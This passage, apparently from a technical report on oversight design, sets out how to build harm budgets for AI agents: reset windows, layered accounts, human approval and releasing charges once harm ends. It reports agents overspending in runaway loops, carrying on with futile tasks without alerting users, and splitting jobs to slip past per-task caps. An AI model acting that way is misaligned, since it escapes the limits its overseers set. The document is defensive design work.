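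Keeping one budget for a dataset is usually easier than keeping one for each person in it. But the same customer may appear in the sales, support and billing records, and three separate budgets would allow three times the exposure. Ravi's guarantee has the same problem because it covers one generating unit, so a power plant with several units gets weaker protection. A plant-level version roughly halves what an attacker learns about such a plant. To keep a budget for each person, the operator must match records across systems, and the resulting list of who was affected by which leak is itself sensitive. For many operators, a single budget for all the data about one group of customers may be a reasonable compromise.

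A budget for the agent is still useful alongside these accounts because it shows which agent is causing the harm, but it can't be the only record of harm that outlives the agent.

### When the budget runs out

An agent that has used up a lifetime budget doesn't have to stop all work. Chen's design can block an action, replace it with the safe alternative or refer it to a person. *Big Bird* (2025), a design for privacy budgets on the web, substitutes an empty value for the person's data when a budget or quota runs out, so the calculation can continue without it. An operator could similarly remove an agent's access to a dataset whose budget has run out and let it continue with tasks that don't need those records. Work that does need them would go to a person or wait.

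Granting more budget means accepting more permanent harm, and the people who bear that harm are rarely the ones who want the work done. The team that runs the agent should therefore not decide alone whether to grant more. If the budget protects a few business customers, the operator can ask them directly. Asking thousands of customers is impractical, so someone outside the team, such as the company's data protection officer, could decide on their behalf. The agent itself must not be able to change the balance.

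In Apple's system, a budget can increase without anyone outside noticing. Tang and colleagues twice saw a budget jump to the number of days since the device created its record. They never learned why, but thought Apple's servers might have triggered it. Anyone with full administrative rights on the computer could also change the balance. In a test version of iOS 11, the researchers found new types of data with their own budgets and a higher loss for emoji, which together raised the daily maximum by at least 29. AppleInsider thought the increase was probably part of normal testing before release. Adding a category of permitted harm to an agent's budget has the same effect as raising the cap, so it should need the same approval.

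An increase to a lifetime budget should raise the cap without resetting the total harm recorded. If the agents have used all 50 units and someone grants 10 more, the account should read 50 out of 60, not 0 out of 10, so that whoever decides on the next increase can see how much permanent harm the agents have already done. If someone routinely grants another 10 units every January, the lifetime budget becomes a one-year window, and permanent harm can again grow without limit.

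## What a daily or per-task reset is good for

A daily cap can stop an agent that goes wrong overnight, though it can't limit harm that lasts for months. Under a cap of 300 units of harm per 30 days, a runaway agent can cause all 300 in one night. A cap of 10 units a day allows the same average but stops the agent after 10.

Runaway loops are a documented problem, at least where the cost is money. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, taken from the public issue trackers of open-source projects. The most severe incident cost one user about $2,150. The full catalogue has 110 entries because it also covers missing budget features, and its largest group, with 27 entries, is retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a step. Two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately. Khan searched specifically for failures, so the catalogue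 shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

Suppose an agent is stuck in a loop that costs 5 cents per attempt and repeats every two seconds, so it spends $1.50 a minute. A daily cap of $20 stops it after about 13 minutes. A monthly cap of $600, which allows the same average spending, lets it run for 6 hours and 40 minutes. An operator can't count on the agent to stop sooner. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents in four environments and found that they kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of alerting the user early.

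A daily reset also suits the people who check the agent's work. If a team can review 40 actions a day and each carries a charge of 0.25 units, a cap of 10 units a day keeps the queue from growing. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' code on GitHub by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. Between the earlier and later parts of each reviewer's record, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the share of approvals from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

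A fixed daily total is also easy to explain and audit. Everyone knows when it returns to zero, and an auditor can recompute it from one day's log, whereas a 30-day rolling total requires every charge from the past 30 days.

A per-task budget also keeps one bad task from blocking unrelated work. If an agent spoils a spreadsheet and uses up its 10 units, it has to stop work on the spreadsheet but can still answer customers' questions. A shared 30-day budget might stop both for weeks. Whoever assigns the work can also decide how much risk each task justifies. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a design for systems in which agents delegate work. In it, each session starts with limits on the total reach of the agents' actions and on irreversible effects, and the agents cannot negotiate these limits.

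People seem to want to decide case by case. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. One group could set standing rules for an agent's spending, messages, deletions and access to private information. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules.

### When a per-task reset is sound

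Setting the total to zero at the end of a task is accurate only if no harm from the task remains. An operator can ensure this by destroying everything the agent could affect. Suppose a programming agent works on a copy of a database inside a temporary virtual machine, with no network access and no real credentials. If the agent ruins the copy, the harm ends when the operator deletes the machine.

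But the code that the agent hands over leaves the machine. If somebody adds it to a live product, a defect in it may cause harm for months, so the operator should count that step against a budget that resets less often. The operator also needs to test that the machine is closed, since the intrusions of 2026 began in training or testing.

The alternative is to check at the end of the task that no effects persist. Whoever runs the check should compare the systems the agent could change with their state before the task, and look for sent messages, new accounts or keys, scheduled jobs and helper agents that are still working. If they find one message sent to a wrong address, the charge for that message moves to a budget that resets less often, and the other charges drop to zero. The check can't rely on the agent's own report, and it only catches harm that is already visible. It would miss a wrong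 invoice that a customer reports 20 days later, so an agent that sends invoices needs more than a per-task budget.

Helper agents make it hard to tell when a task has ended. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a coordinator that gives two workers one unit of budget each. The controlling software loses contact with a worker, marks it as dead and refunds its unit. If the worker was merely slow, it may still finish after another agent has spent the refund, so one unit of budget has allowed two units of effects. The proposed remedy is to hold back the budget for uncertain work until the outcome is clear, or to count it as spent.

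### When one assignment gets many allowances

Suppose an agent has to email 1,000 customers. Each email is expected to use 0.1 units of its harm budget, which is capped at 10 units per task. If the whole job is one task, the agent must stop after 100 emails. If it divides the job into ten tasks of 100 emails, it can send all 1,000, using 100 units in total without exceeding the cap on any task. The agent might do this without trying to evade the limit, because splitting a long job among helpers is a normal way to finish it sooner.

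Khan's catalogue has 11 entries in which delegating to helpers led to overspending. A shared budget prevents this only if the counter can handle several agents at once. In one of Khan's tests, helpers that drew on the same budget without coordination exceeded it in all 30 runs, but in none of 30 runs when a lock let only one helper update the counter at a time.

All agents together must stay within one system budget, whether they work in turn or side by side, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires. *Bounded Agents* has a related rule that ceilings can only decrease as work passes from one agent to the next, but that rule alone would not limit the total. An agent with a ceiling of 10 units could give five helpers 8 units each. *Agent Contracts* also returns helpers' unused budget to a shared pool, which is safe only if those helpers have really finished.

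The harm budget should therefore cover the whole assignment a person gave, and harm from every subtask, retry and helper should count against it. Only a person should be able to start a new budget.

Even then, tasks can differ greatly in length. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a marketing article about how three of Anthropic's customers use Claude Code, gives an idea of the range. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and he usually has three or four sessions open at once. At the software company Gusto, one engineer works in bursts of about 20 minutes, and another had started 2,425 sessions since December, or roughly ten a day. A cap of 10 units of harm per session would allow 100 units across ten sessions in a day, but only 10 in one overnight session.

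If the budget resets only when a task ends, a three-week task has a fixed three-week window. An agent that uses up the cap in the first two days must then stop or ask permission to act during the remaining 19 days, even if all the harm ended within hours. Once tasks regularly last more than a day, resetting the budget by the clock works better than resetting it at the end of each task.

### Rolling or calendar periods

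Engineers who keep online services running have long used time-based "error budgets", which set how many failures a service may have in a given period. If 99.9 per cent of requests should succeed, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them. When the budget runs out, the team typically stops releasing new features and works on reliability.

Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a guide to setting reliability targets, says that rolling windows are closer to users' experience and calendar windows closer to business planning. Users still remember an outage on the last day of a month when the next month begins. Managers may assign staff to projects every quarter and need figures for that quarter. In one of Google's examples, a service is allowed 109,897 failed requests in four weeks, and a 20-hour database repair causes 72,000 failures. If the repair ended just before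 a calendar reset, the team would have its full budget back the next day. With a rolling window, it would have about 38,000 failures left until the outage was four weeks old.

Google also recommends using a whole number of weeks. A 30-day window sometimes includes four weekends and sometimes five, so the total can change just because of the extra weekend. An operator whose agent causes harm that lasts 30 days should round up to 35 days rather than down to 28.

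For general use, Google prefers a four-week rolling window, with weekly summaries for prioritizing tasks and quarterly reports for planning. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Measurement Windows* also recommends rolling periods, with 7 days for early warnings, 30 for compliance and 90 for trends. These recommendations rest on practical experience rather than a comparison of different lengths. They also concern failures whose harm often ends soon after the outage, so the four-week window offers little guidance on how long an agent's harm should count. But the distinction between user experience and planning also applies to agents. An operator can report an agent's harm by calendar month while using a rolling total to decide when the agent must stop.

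### Whether a deadline invites spending

A calendar reset may also encourage people to use up an allowance before it expires. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) tested this on purchases by the US federal government, where budgets expire at the end of the fiscal year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and information technology projects from the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings. Without the ratings, the rush could mean that agencies had sensibly kept money back for emergencies and then bought things they needed.

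Liebman and Mahoney also studied the gains from letting agencies keep unused money for the next year. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they acknowledged that this gives Congress less control and lets officials put off spending, but thought the benefits worth the risks. For a harm budget, carrying over unused allowance would be a mistake, because the cap would no longer stop a burst. After 20 idle days under a cap of 10 units a day, an agent could cause 210 units of harm on the next day. A rolling window avoids this problem and also has no deadline at which unused allowance disappears.

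The federal study is about human organisations, and its result may apply more to the people who assign an agent's work than to the agent. A team with 6 units of harm budget left at 11 p.m. might approve a doubtful job because unused units expire at midnight.

Experiments with agents give mixed results, and they measure spending on computing and tools rather than harm. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), three models worked on questions that cheap evidence could settle, with budgets of 90, 240 and 480 cost units. All three spent more with larger budgets. GPT-5.4's average rose from 34 to 90 units and Gemini's from 116 to 248. Gemini used an expensive research tool that the questions didn't require in 1.4 per cent of tasks under the smallest budget and 19.4 per cent under the largest.

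*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The number of calls that agents made to other software depended more on the difficulty of the task than on the stated allowance. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,835 attempts by agents to repair small programs. The agent used an average of 9,281 tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) when a budget was stated but not enforced, and 10,088 when no budget was mentioned. None of these experiments included an allowance that expired or renewed, and there seems to be no published test of whether agents take more risks just before a reset.

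### The cost of stopping too often

Small allowances stop useful work along with harmful work. In the main experiment by Nabi and colleagues, enforcing a token cap reduced the share of programs repaired from 73.5 to 53.5 per cent, though it also cut the tokens used per repaired program to about a twelfth. On a smaller set of programs, the agent succeeded 63.0 per cent of the time with a budget for about one attempt, 70.8 per cent with a budget for two and 82.4 per cent with a budget for four.

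Telling the agent about the cap didn't help. It repaired 57.9 per cent of the programs when it knew the cap and 60.7 per cent when the researchers replaced the notice with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. These results come from tight caps and one fairly small open model, so they can't be used to predict how much work a business would lose under a harm budget. They do suggest that an operator should test how much work a cap prevents, and shouldn't expect a warning in the prompt to recover that work.

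If the agent asks for approval instead of stopping, someone has to review each request carefully. In Anthropic's August 2026 test with planted dangerous commands, paid testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated classifier's rate stayed flat throughout the session. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

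Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. The difference suggests that people can still look critically at a request that concerns a whole job, although plans may also contain more to disagree with. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges.

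Anthropic published these figures to support making its own automated check the default in a product it sells. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether those who did differed from the rest.

In Yan's independent experiment, participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with these rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than an automated reviewer. Approving every action therefore blocked slightly more overreach than automated review, the reverse of Anthropic's result, though the gap is too small to mean much in a study of this size. People had approved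 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under standing rules. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, but the result shows that asking people fewer questions doesn't by itself make them answer better.

Too many requests can also lead users to remove the limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. But less frequent approval doesn't necessarily mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users more often enabled automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often.

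An operator can estimate the number of approval requests before choosing a cap. If an agent's charges come to about 60 units a day and each approval allows one more unit, someone has to answer about 60 requests a day. If each approval allows 10 units, there are about six, and the reviewer has time to look at what the agent did with the last 10. Even if people always approve, that alone doesn't justify raising the cap. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than a real preference.

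### Choosing a short reset

A per-task reset is enough on its own if, when the task ends, the operator destroys everything the agent could affect or checks that none of its effects persist. A single budget must cover the whole assignment, including the work of any helpers, and a time limit should catch tasks that run for days.

If harm can outlast the task, the operator needs a budget that resets less often to limit the total. A daily cap is worth adding when the agent could cause more harm in a day than the operator can tolerate at once, or more than the team can review. The cap should cover a rolling 24 hours, so that the agent can't use two days' allowance around midnight, and be high enough that the agent rarely reaches it on a normal day.

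The operator doesn't need a short reset if the team can deal with the longer account's whole budget in a single day. If that account allows 10 units of harm per 30 days and the team can deal with 10 in a day, a daily cap of 10 would never stop the agent sooner than the 30-day limit does, and a lower cap would only interrupt it more often.

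## Combining windows and releasing charges after recovery

An operator can charge each action to both a daily cap, which limits bursts, and a longer account, which limits outstanding harm. If the action could do permanent harm, the operator also charges the permanent part of the harm to a lifetime account. The agent may go ahead only if every account has room for the charge.

### One action, three accounts

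Suppose a wholesaler's agent plans to email a new price list to 300 customers. Based on past audits, the operator expects such a mailing to cause 3 units of harm. Wrong prices, which customers may rely on for up to a month, account for 2.8 units. The other 0.2 units cover the risk that one customer's confidential discount reaches a competitor, a leak that nobody could undo.

| Account | Cap | Already used | Charge for the mailing | Total if the agent sends it |
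|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling 24 hours | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Rolling 35 days | 40 | 38 | 2.8 | 40.8 |
| Lifetime | 50 | 12 | 0.2 | 12.2 |

The mailing fits the 24-hour and lifetime caps but would push the 35-day account over its cap, so the agent can't send it. A daily budget alone would have allowed it. The agent can wait for older charges to leave the 35-day account, ask a person, or send fewer emails. It could email 200 customers immediately, which would bring the 35-day account to about 39.9 units.

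The software should check every account before the agent acts, then enter the charge in all of them or in none. If it charged the 24-hour account first and only then found the 35-day account full, a mailing that never went out would use up 3 units of the day's allowance. Two agents that checked at the same moment could also both claim the last free units. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler avoid both problems by having the software reserve the charge in every account in a single step. The software confirms the reservation when the agent acts and cancels it if the agent doesn't. In their test, which ran in the memory of one computer, reserving and confirming a charge in three linked accounts took a median of 2.6 millionths of a second. A real system would need more time to store each charge permanently and keep several machines in agreement.

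The caps also have to be set together. If harm lasts 30 days, the daily cap of 10 units alone would allow 300 units outstanding, and the 35-day account lowers that to 40. But an agent that used its whole daily cap would fill the 35-day account in four days and then have to wait about a month. To work steadily, it would have to stay near 1.1 units a day. A daily cap of 4 would spread the same 40 units over at least ten days, giving the operator more time to find a fault before the account is full. If the operator's harm limit includes permanent harm, the operator has to divide that limit between the 35-day and lifetime caps, which together allow 90 units here.

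*AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, recommends layered limits on an agent's spending, with one per reasoning cycle to catch runaway loops, one per task to catch too much work on a single request, and one per day to catch sustained heavy use. The checks run before each call and outside the agent, so a manipulated prompt can't bypass them. As spending nears the daily limit, the system slows the agent down, and it stops only runaway sessions completely. Slowing the agent would suit a harm budget too, because people could investigate the cause while some work continues. But AWS's longest limit covers only a day, so none of the limits could hold a charge for harm that lasts a month.

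### What a shared budget achieved in simulation

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose accounts layered by owner rather than by time, so a purchase counts against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole firm. In their simulation of fifty purchasing agents, the firm tolerates $250,000 of losses per window of 1,000 time steps.

In a calm step, each agent has a 0.05 per cent chance of proposing a purchase. A price alert raises this to 5 per cent for a burst of 50 steps, so a run has about 24 proposals in the calm steps and 125 in the burst. A typical purchase costs about $15,000. The firm recovers 75 per cent of the value on average, but the cautious charge to the budget is 52 per cent.

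Losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance when each agent had a separate limit. With the shared budget, they averaged 48 per cent of the tolerance, or about $120,000, and none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance. Losses stayed that low because the budget charged 52 cents for each dollar of purchases, while the firm lost only 25 cents. Doubling the cap to use the spare half led to overruns in as many as 33 per cent of simulated runs.

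The shared budget's advantage grew with the number of agents. Ten agents with separate limits stayed within the tolerance, but two hundred reached 9.7 times it and a thousand reached 48 times. The shared budget held average losses near 48 per cent of the tolerance however many agents there were. When an attack split a $1.5 million transfer into many small orders, the separate limits let the whole amount through, while the shared budget allowed $459,000, regardless of how small the orders were. At 52 cents per dollar, that comes to $239,000 in charges, just under the cap.

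A simpler safeguard is a circuit breaker that stops all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance. With instant observation, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance, because the breaker acts only after the last purchase has gone through. With a lag of 50 steps, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, nearly as much as with no breaker. The lag was as long as the burst, so the agents had done most of their buying before the losses showed. A budget that counts only discovered harm also reacts too late.

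The shared budget works only if the charges are about right. When every charge was halved, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 per cent of runs, and the account showed no warning. When the charges were quadrupled, only 5 per cent of the proposed purchases by value went ahead. It is safer to start with charges that are too high, because work would stop and an operator would quickly notice. The agent must not choose the category that sets its own charge. When attackers could pass off final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77 per cent of runs.

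Recovery can also get worse when many things go wrong at once. When such a burst cut average recovery from 75 to 25 per cent, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 per cent of runs, even though the account still showed room. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39 per cent of runs, and a delay of ten was no better than leaving the charges unchanged. An operator whose repair team is slower in a crisis can base its ordinary charges on crisis recovery so that it doesn't depend on quick detection, but the agent will then do less on calm days.

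Charging for the remaining loss allowed more work than charging the full price of every purchase. With a mix of refundable and final purchases, the firm could make 1.8 times as many purchases by value. This ratio fell to 1.2 as the kinds of purchase became more alike.

The burst is an assumption, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for evidence of it in 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of agents. In one test, a single planted instruction led to the same outside action in an average of 84 per cent of the runs where agents encountered it. This supports the idea that agents with a shared trigger act alike, but recordings of test tasks can't show how often such triggers occur in a real firm.

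### When the budget runs out early

Only one of the experiments dealt with resets. It spread a campaign of losses over three windows, and a budget that reset at each boundary let 72 per cent of the campaign through. The alternative was a single account for all three windows, with a cap of 1.5 times the tolerance. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler give no figures for this alternative but call it "an outage or a no-op", meaning that it either stopped the work or made no difference.

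The outage probably came from the size of the cap. In the main simulation, ordinary purchases use about 85 per cent of the budget in one window, so three windows would need about 2.5 times the tolerance. A cap of 1.5 times would run out before the end of the second window, even without a burst. The experiment shows that per-window resets can miss a slow campaign, but it doesn't show that long accounts are useless. An operator that sets a long cap below the agent's ordinary needs should expect the agent to stop, and must then either accept more outstanding harm or give the agent less to do.

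A burst can cause the same shortage in a single window. With the cap equal to the tolerance, all ordinary purchases before the burst went ahead, as did 14 per cent of those proposed during it. The budget was then empty, so later ordinary purchases had to wait for the next window, a problem computer scientists call *starvation*. After a burst, a 24-hour account has room again the next day, but a 35-day account may have none for five weeks.

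One remedy is to give each workflow its own share of the budget. When one workflow went wrong in the simulation, 48 per cent of another workflow's purchases went ahead without a sub-budget, and 89 per cent went ahead with a sub-budget of 60 per cent of the total. Limiting each agent to 5 per cent of the budget also cut the value the order-splitting attackers could move, from $459,000 to $200,000.

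Another remedy is to let an authority approve a limited number of extra actions. With up to 50 approvals per window, ordinary work after the burst recovered to 93 per cent, and the firm took on another $75,000 of exposure. The software leaves the cap unchanged and charges each approved action to a separate account for exceptions, so an auditor can see which losses someone chose to accept.

The simulation does not count approved losses as overruns. That works for checking whether the software allowed excess losses without approval, but it understates overruns for an operator whose harm limit reflects what its customers or repair staff can bear, because an approved loss does as much damage as any other. Such an operator should fit the ordinary cap and the exceptions within the same limit. With a limit of $250,000 and up to $75,000 for exceptions, the ordinary cap would be $175,000. The operator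 should also limit the number of approvals, as 50 in a trading day may already be more than one person can review carefully.

The study did not test refunds, use recovery times from real incidents or look for the best window length. In the simulation, a charge stays in the account until the window ends, even if the firm could have returned the goods the next morning. As Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge, leaving out refunds may overstate how much work is lost under the budget. An operator could recover some of that work by releasing a charge once the harm has ended.

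### A counter with no fixed period

Contactless payment cards in the European Union use a counter that resets after an event instead of on a date. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows card providers to let customers make contactless payments of up to €50 each without a PIN or another strong proof of identity. Customers must give that proof again once their contactless payments since they last did so exceed €150 in total or five in number.

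According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the provider can limit either the total amount or the number of payments, and may ask for proof of identity before that limit is reached. The choice matters because five payments of €50 come to €250. The EBA explains in another answer that only payments that went through count towards the number.

Time alone never resets the counter. In Vivid Money's *What are the limits for contactless payments?*, a customer makes seven payments of €20 in January, and an eighth in February fails because the total would reach €160. The customer can reset the counter by using the PIN in a shop or at a cash machine. According to the EBA, proving identity for an online payment does not reset it, presumably because that doesn't show who is holding the card.

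This works well against a theft the owner hasn't noticed. Under the limit on the amount, a thief who doesn't know the PIN can spend at most about €150, whether the owner notices after an hour or a month. If the counter reset each midnight, the thief could spend another €150 every day.

A correct PIN shows only that the right person probably has the card, and it doesn't return money that a thief has already spent. The contactless counter is therefore a good precedent for renewing an agent's permission after a person has checked its work, but it doesn't justify releasing charges for harm already done. If a reviewer finds three wrong invoices among an agent's last 100, the agent may be fit to continue, but the three customers still have the wrong bills.

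Regulators can also base a firm's limit partly on its record of losses. In the United Kingdom, banks and payment providers with strong fraud controls have been able to set their own contactless limits since 19 March 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The regulator warns that a significant rise in fraud could indicate that payments fall outside the exemption.

### What proves that harm has ended

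Before releasing a charge, the operator needs evidence that the harm has reached the end point the operator chose when estimating its persistence. The table lists the evidence needed for three common harms and the part of each charge that should remain.

| Harm | Evidence for release | Who certifies it | What stays charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed credential | The system rejects the old key and everything created with it, and the logs show no unexplained activity | Security staff | Data that someone has already read |
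| Degraded service | The restored system passes its checks, works normally and has no backlog | The system's owner | Losses from the outage that nobody has made good |
| Mistaken message | The recipients confirm the correction and have dealt with any decisions based on the error | Someone outside the team that runs the agent, using the recipients' replies | The share of recipients who haven't replied, and any secret disclosed |

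For a credential, showing that the old key no longer works isn't enough, because someone who had the key may have used it to make another. AWS re:Post, Amazon's help site for its cloud customers, advises replacing the keys, revoking temporary credentials, and searching the account's log for new keys, permissions or roles that nobody authorised. Sessions that began before the revocation may still be open, and another re:Post answer explains how to end them, wait for the change to reach every region, and confirm that the log shows nothing unexpected.

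The AWS security blog adds that the account's owner should work out what the exposed credentials could have created, changed or deleted. If the logs record an intruder downloading a customer list, the operator can release the charge for the working key but not the charge for the data, which belongs in the lifetime account. If the logs are incomplete, the operator can't rule out that someone read the list, and should keep the charge for the data.

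The US standards agency NIST sets out a sequence of checks for restoring a service in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). Before putting the restored system back online, staff should look for signs of compromise, fix the cause of the incident, and verify that the restoration is correct. They then confirm with the system's owners that normal operations have returned, and monitor its performance. The organisation declares the recovery over when set criteria are met. An operator should write those criteria before an incident, when nobody is impatient to restart the agent.

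NIST wrote this guidance for security incidents, but the checks also apply to a database an agent deleted by mistake. They cover the system, not the people who depended on it. If a booking service comes back but 40 customers still have no booking, the operator can release only the charge for the outage.

No comparable guidance seems to exist for a mistaken message. Sending a correction proves very little, and a read receipt shows only that somebody opened it. In a useful reply, the recipient confirms the correct information and says what they did in the meantime. The operator can release the charge in parts as replies arrive. If sending a wrong price to 300 customers incurs a charge of 3 units, 240 satisfactory replies release 2.4 units and leave 0.6 for the other 60 customers. Customers who place much larger orders than the rest should account for a larger share of the charge.

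### Who may release a charge

The agent can collect evidence of recovery, but neither it nor the team that runs it should certify the recovery, because each release lets the agent do more. For simple cases, the operator can use an automatic test that neither the agent nor its team can change, such as a daily attempt to log in with the old key. Someone outside the team should decide the other cases.

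A control on deletions shows how software can enforce such a rule. After an incident in which data or services were deleted, one team capped hourly deletions of each kind of resource in each part of its computing system (AI Engineer, 2026). People can override the cap in exceptional cases, but the override does not work inside an agent's session, so the agent can only ask a person to run the command. The command that releases a charge could have the same restriction.

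Each release should leave a record of the harm, the evidence, the date and the person who accepted it. The operator can then restore the charge if the evidence turns out to be wrong. OpenAI's changing description of the Medicare case shows why restoring a charge may be necessary. If the agent has already used the freed allowance, the restored charge may take the account over its cap. The agent should then stop or ask until there is room again.

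### How much to release

The amount to release depends on what the original charge covered. Suppose an agent orders $10,000 of goods by mistake, and the operator uses the 52 per cent charge from Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, so the account shows $5,200. If the supplier later refunds $7,500, the remaining loss is $2,500, so the operator should release $2,700. Releasing the whole refund would count part of it twice, because the charge already assumed that the firm would get some of its money back.

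But until the refund arrives, the firm is short $10,000, and the account shows only about half of that. Charging only the loss that remains after recovery is right for a lifetime account but too low for an account of outstanding harm. The long window should start with the full $10,000. When the refund comes, the operator releases $7,500 and, if it has no prospect of recovering the other $2,500, moves that amount to the lifetime account. If the lifetime account already holds an estimate of that loss, the operator should replace the estimate with $2,500 instead of adding to it.

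Releases should apply to the long account but not to the 24-hour one. If an agent deletes a table and restores it within minutes, 40 times in a day, there may be no outstanding harm by evening, but something is clearly wrong with the agent. If the 24-hour account allowed releases, each repair would refill it, and the agent might never reach the cap. The operator can remove the charge for a cancelled action from every account, because the action never happened.

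Releasing charges when evidence shows the harm has ended can allow an agent considerably more work than a long fixed window. For the ten incidents used for the survival curve, a 45-day window with a cap of 10 units allows 0.22 units of harm a day. If the operator released each charge on the day the harm ended, the agent could cause up to 0.59 units a day, because the harm lasted at least 16.9 days on average. If the evidence took another five days to arrive, the agent could cause up to 0.46 units a day, about twice as much as under the window.

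Outstanding harm stays within the cap as long as the charges are high enough and every release is correct. A harm that lasts 200 days stays in the account for 200 days, whereas the 45-day window would have dropped it. Gathering evidence of recovery takes work, which may not be worthwhile for thousands of tiny charges. An operator could let those expire in an ordinary window and require evidence only for charges above, say, half a unit.

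### When proof never comes

Some recipients will never reply, and some logs will be missing. If the operator keeps every charge without proof of recovery in the long account, the account slowly fills up. If an agent causes one unit of harm a day and recovery is never proven for 5 per cent of it, those charges alone would fill a 40-unit account in about 800 days. The agent would have noticeably less room well before then.

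An operator who lets unproven charges fade is again treating the passage of time as proof. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a steadily fading risk score drops below its threshold after a fixed wait. In the paper's own design, the score stops fading after certain clear rule violations.

The operator can instead give each charge a review date, for instance the point by which 90% of harms of that kind have ended. The agent gets the allowance back only if somebody checks again on that date and finds evidence of recovery, or accepts a substitute that the operator defined in advance. For a wrong price in a quotation, the substitute could be a record that the offer has expired and that the firm has settled every order placed under it. A customer's silence would not be enough by itself.

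If there is still no proof, the operator moves the remaining charge to the lifetime account and treats the harm as permanent. This frees room in the long account but uses up part of a cap that never renews, so the harm doesn't drop out of the records with time. If proof turns up later, the operator can reduce the lifetime charge by the amount proved.

Sometimes the operator could get the proof but prefers not to. For example, it may hesitate to revoke a leaked key because other programs depend on that key. Because the harm is still outstanding, the charge should stay in the long account, even past the review date, until somebody replaces the key.

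## Testing the chosen windows on an agent's record

Before relying on a window, an operator can try it on an invented case and then on the agent's own log. Suppose a customer-service agent answers 100 messages a day. Its wrong replies together cause one unit of harm a day, and each unit lasts 30 days. The operator counts an expected harm of 0.01 units against the budget when the agent sends each reply, and wants no more than 10 units outstanding at once.

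### Ninety days under three counters

With a daily cap of 2 units, the agent never has to stop, because it uses only half its allowance. It causes 90 units of harm in 90 days. Outstanding harm passes the limit on day 11 and levels off at 30 units on day 30.

At one unit a day, the agent reaches a cap of 10 units in a rolling 30-day window after 10 days. For the next 20 days it must stop or ask permission. The first day's charges drop out of the window on day 31, and another day's charges drop out on each of the next nine days, so the agent works at full pace through day 40 and then stops for another 20 days. Over the 90 days it works for 30, causes 30 units and never has more than 10 outstanding.

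A fading counter with a cap of 10 and a half-life of 30 days loses about 2.3 per cent of its total each day. Because early charges fade while new ones arrive, the agent takes 11.4 days to reach the cap. After that, it has room for 0.23 units a day (0.693 × 10/30), or about 23 replies.

outstanding on day 30 = 11.4 + (18.6 × 0.23) = 15.7 units

caused by day 90 = 11.4 + (78.6 × 0.23) = 29.5 units

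The agent can keep answering some customers, but outstanding harm is above the limit for 27 days. Reducing the cap to 8 units lowers the peak to 12.8, and a cap of 7 lowers it to 11.3. A cap of 6.1 meets the limit, with a peak of 9.9, but only because this agent causes harm at a steady pace. An agent that could use its whole allowance in one burst would need the cap of 5.9 from the earlier worst-case formula.

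| Counter | Harm caused in 90 days | Peak outstanding | Days above the limit | Replies blocked, out of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, cap 2 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| Rolling 30 days, cap 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Fading, cap 10 | 29.5 | 15.7 | 27 | About 6,050 |
| Fading, cap 5.9 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 0 | About 7,230 |

The two 10-unit caps allow almost the same harm and block almost the same number of replies, but the rolling window leaves customers without the agent for 20 days at a time. With charges this small, the operator can avoid these stops by adding a daily cap of a third of a unit to the rolling window. The agent then answers 33 messages every day, causes about 30 units of harm in 90 days and stays within the limit. For this agent, that combination is better than the fading counter.

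### Which wrong estimate does more damage

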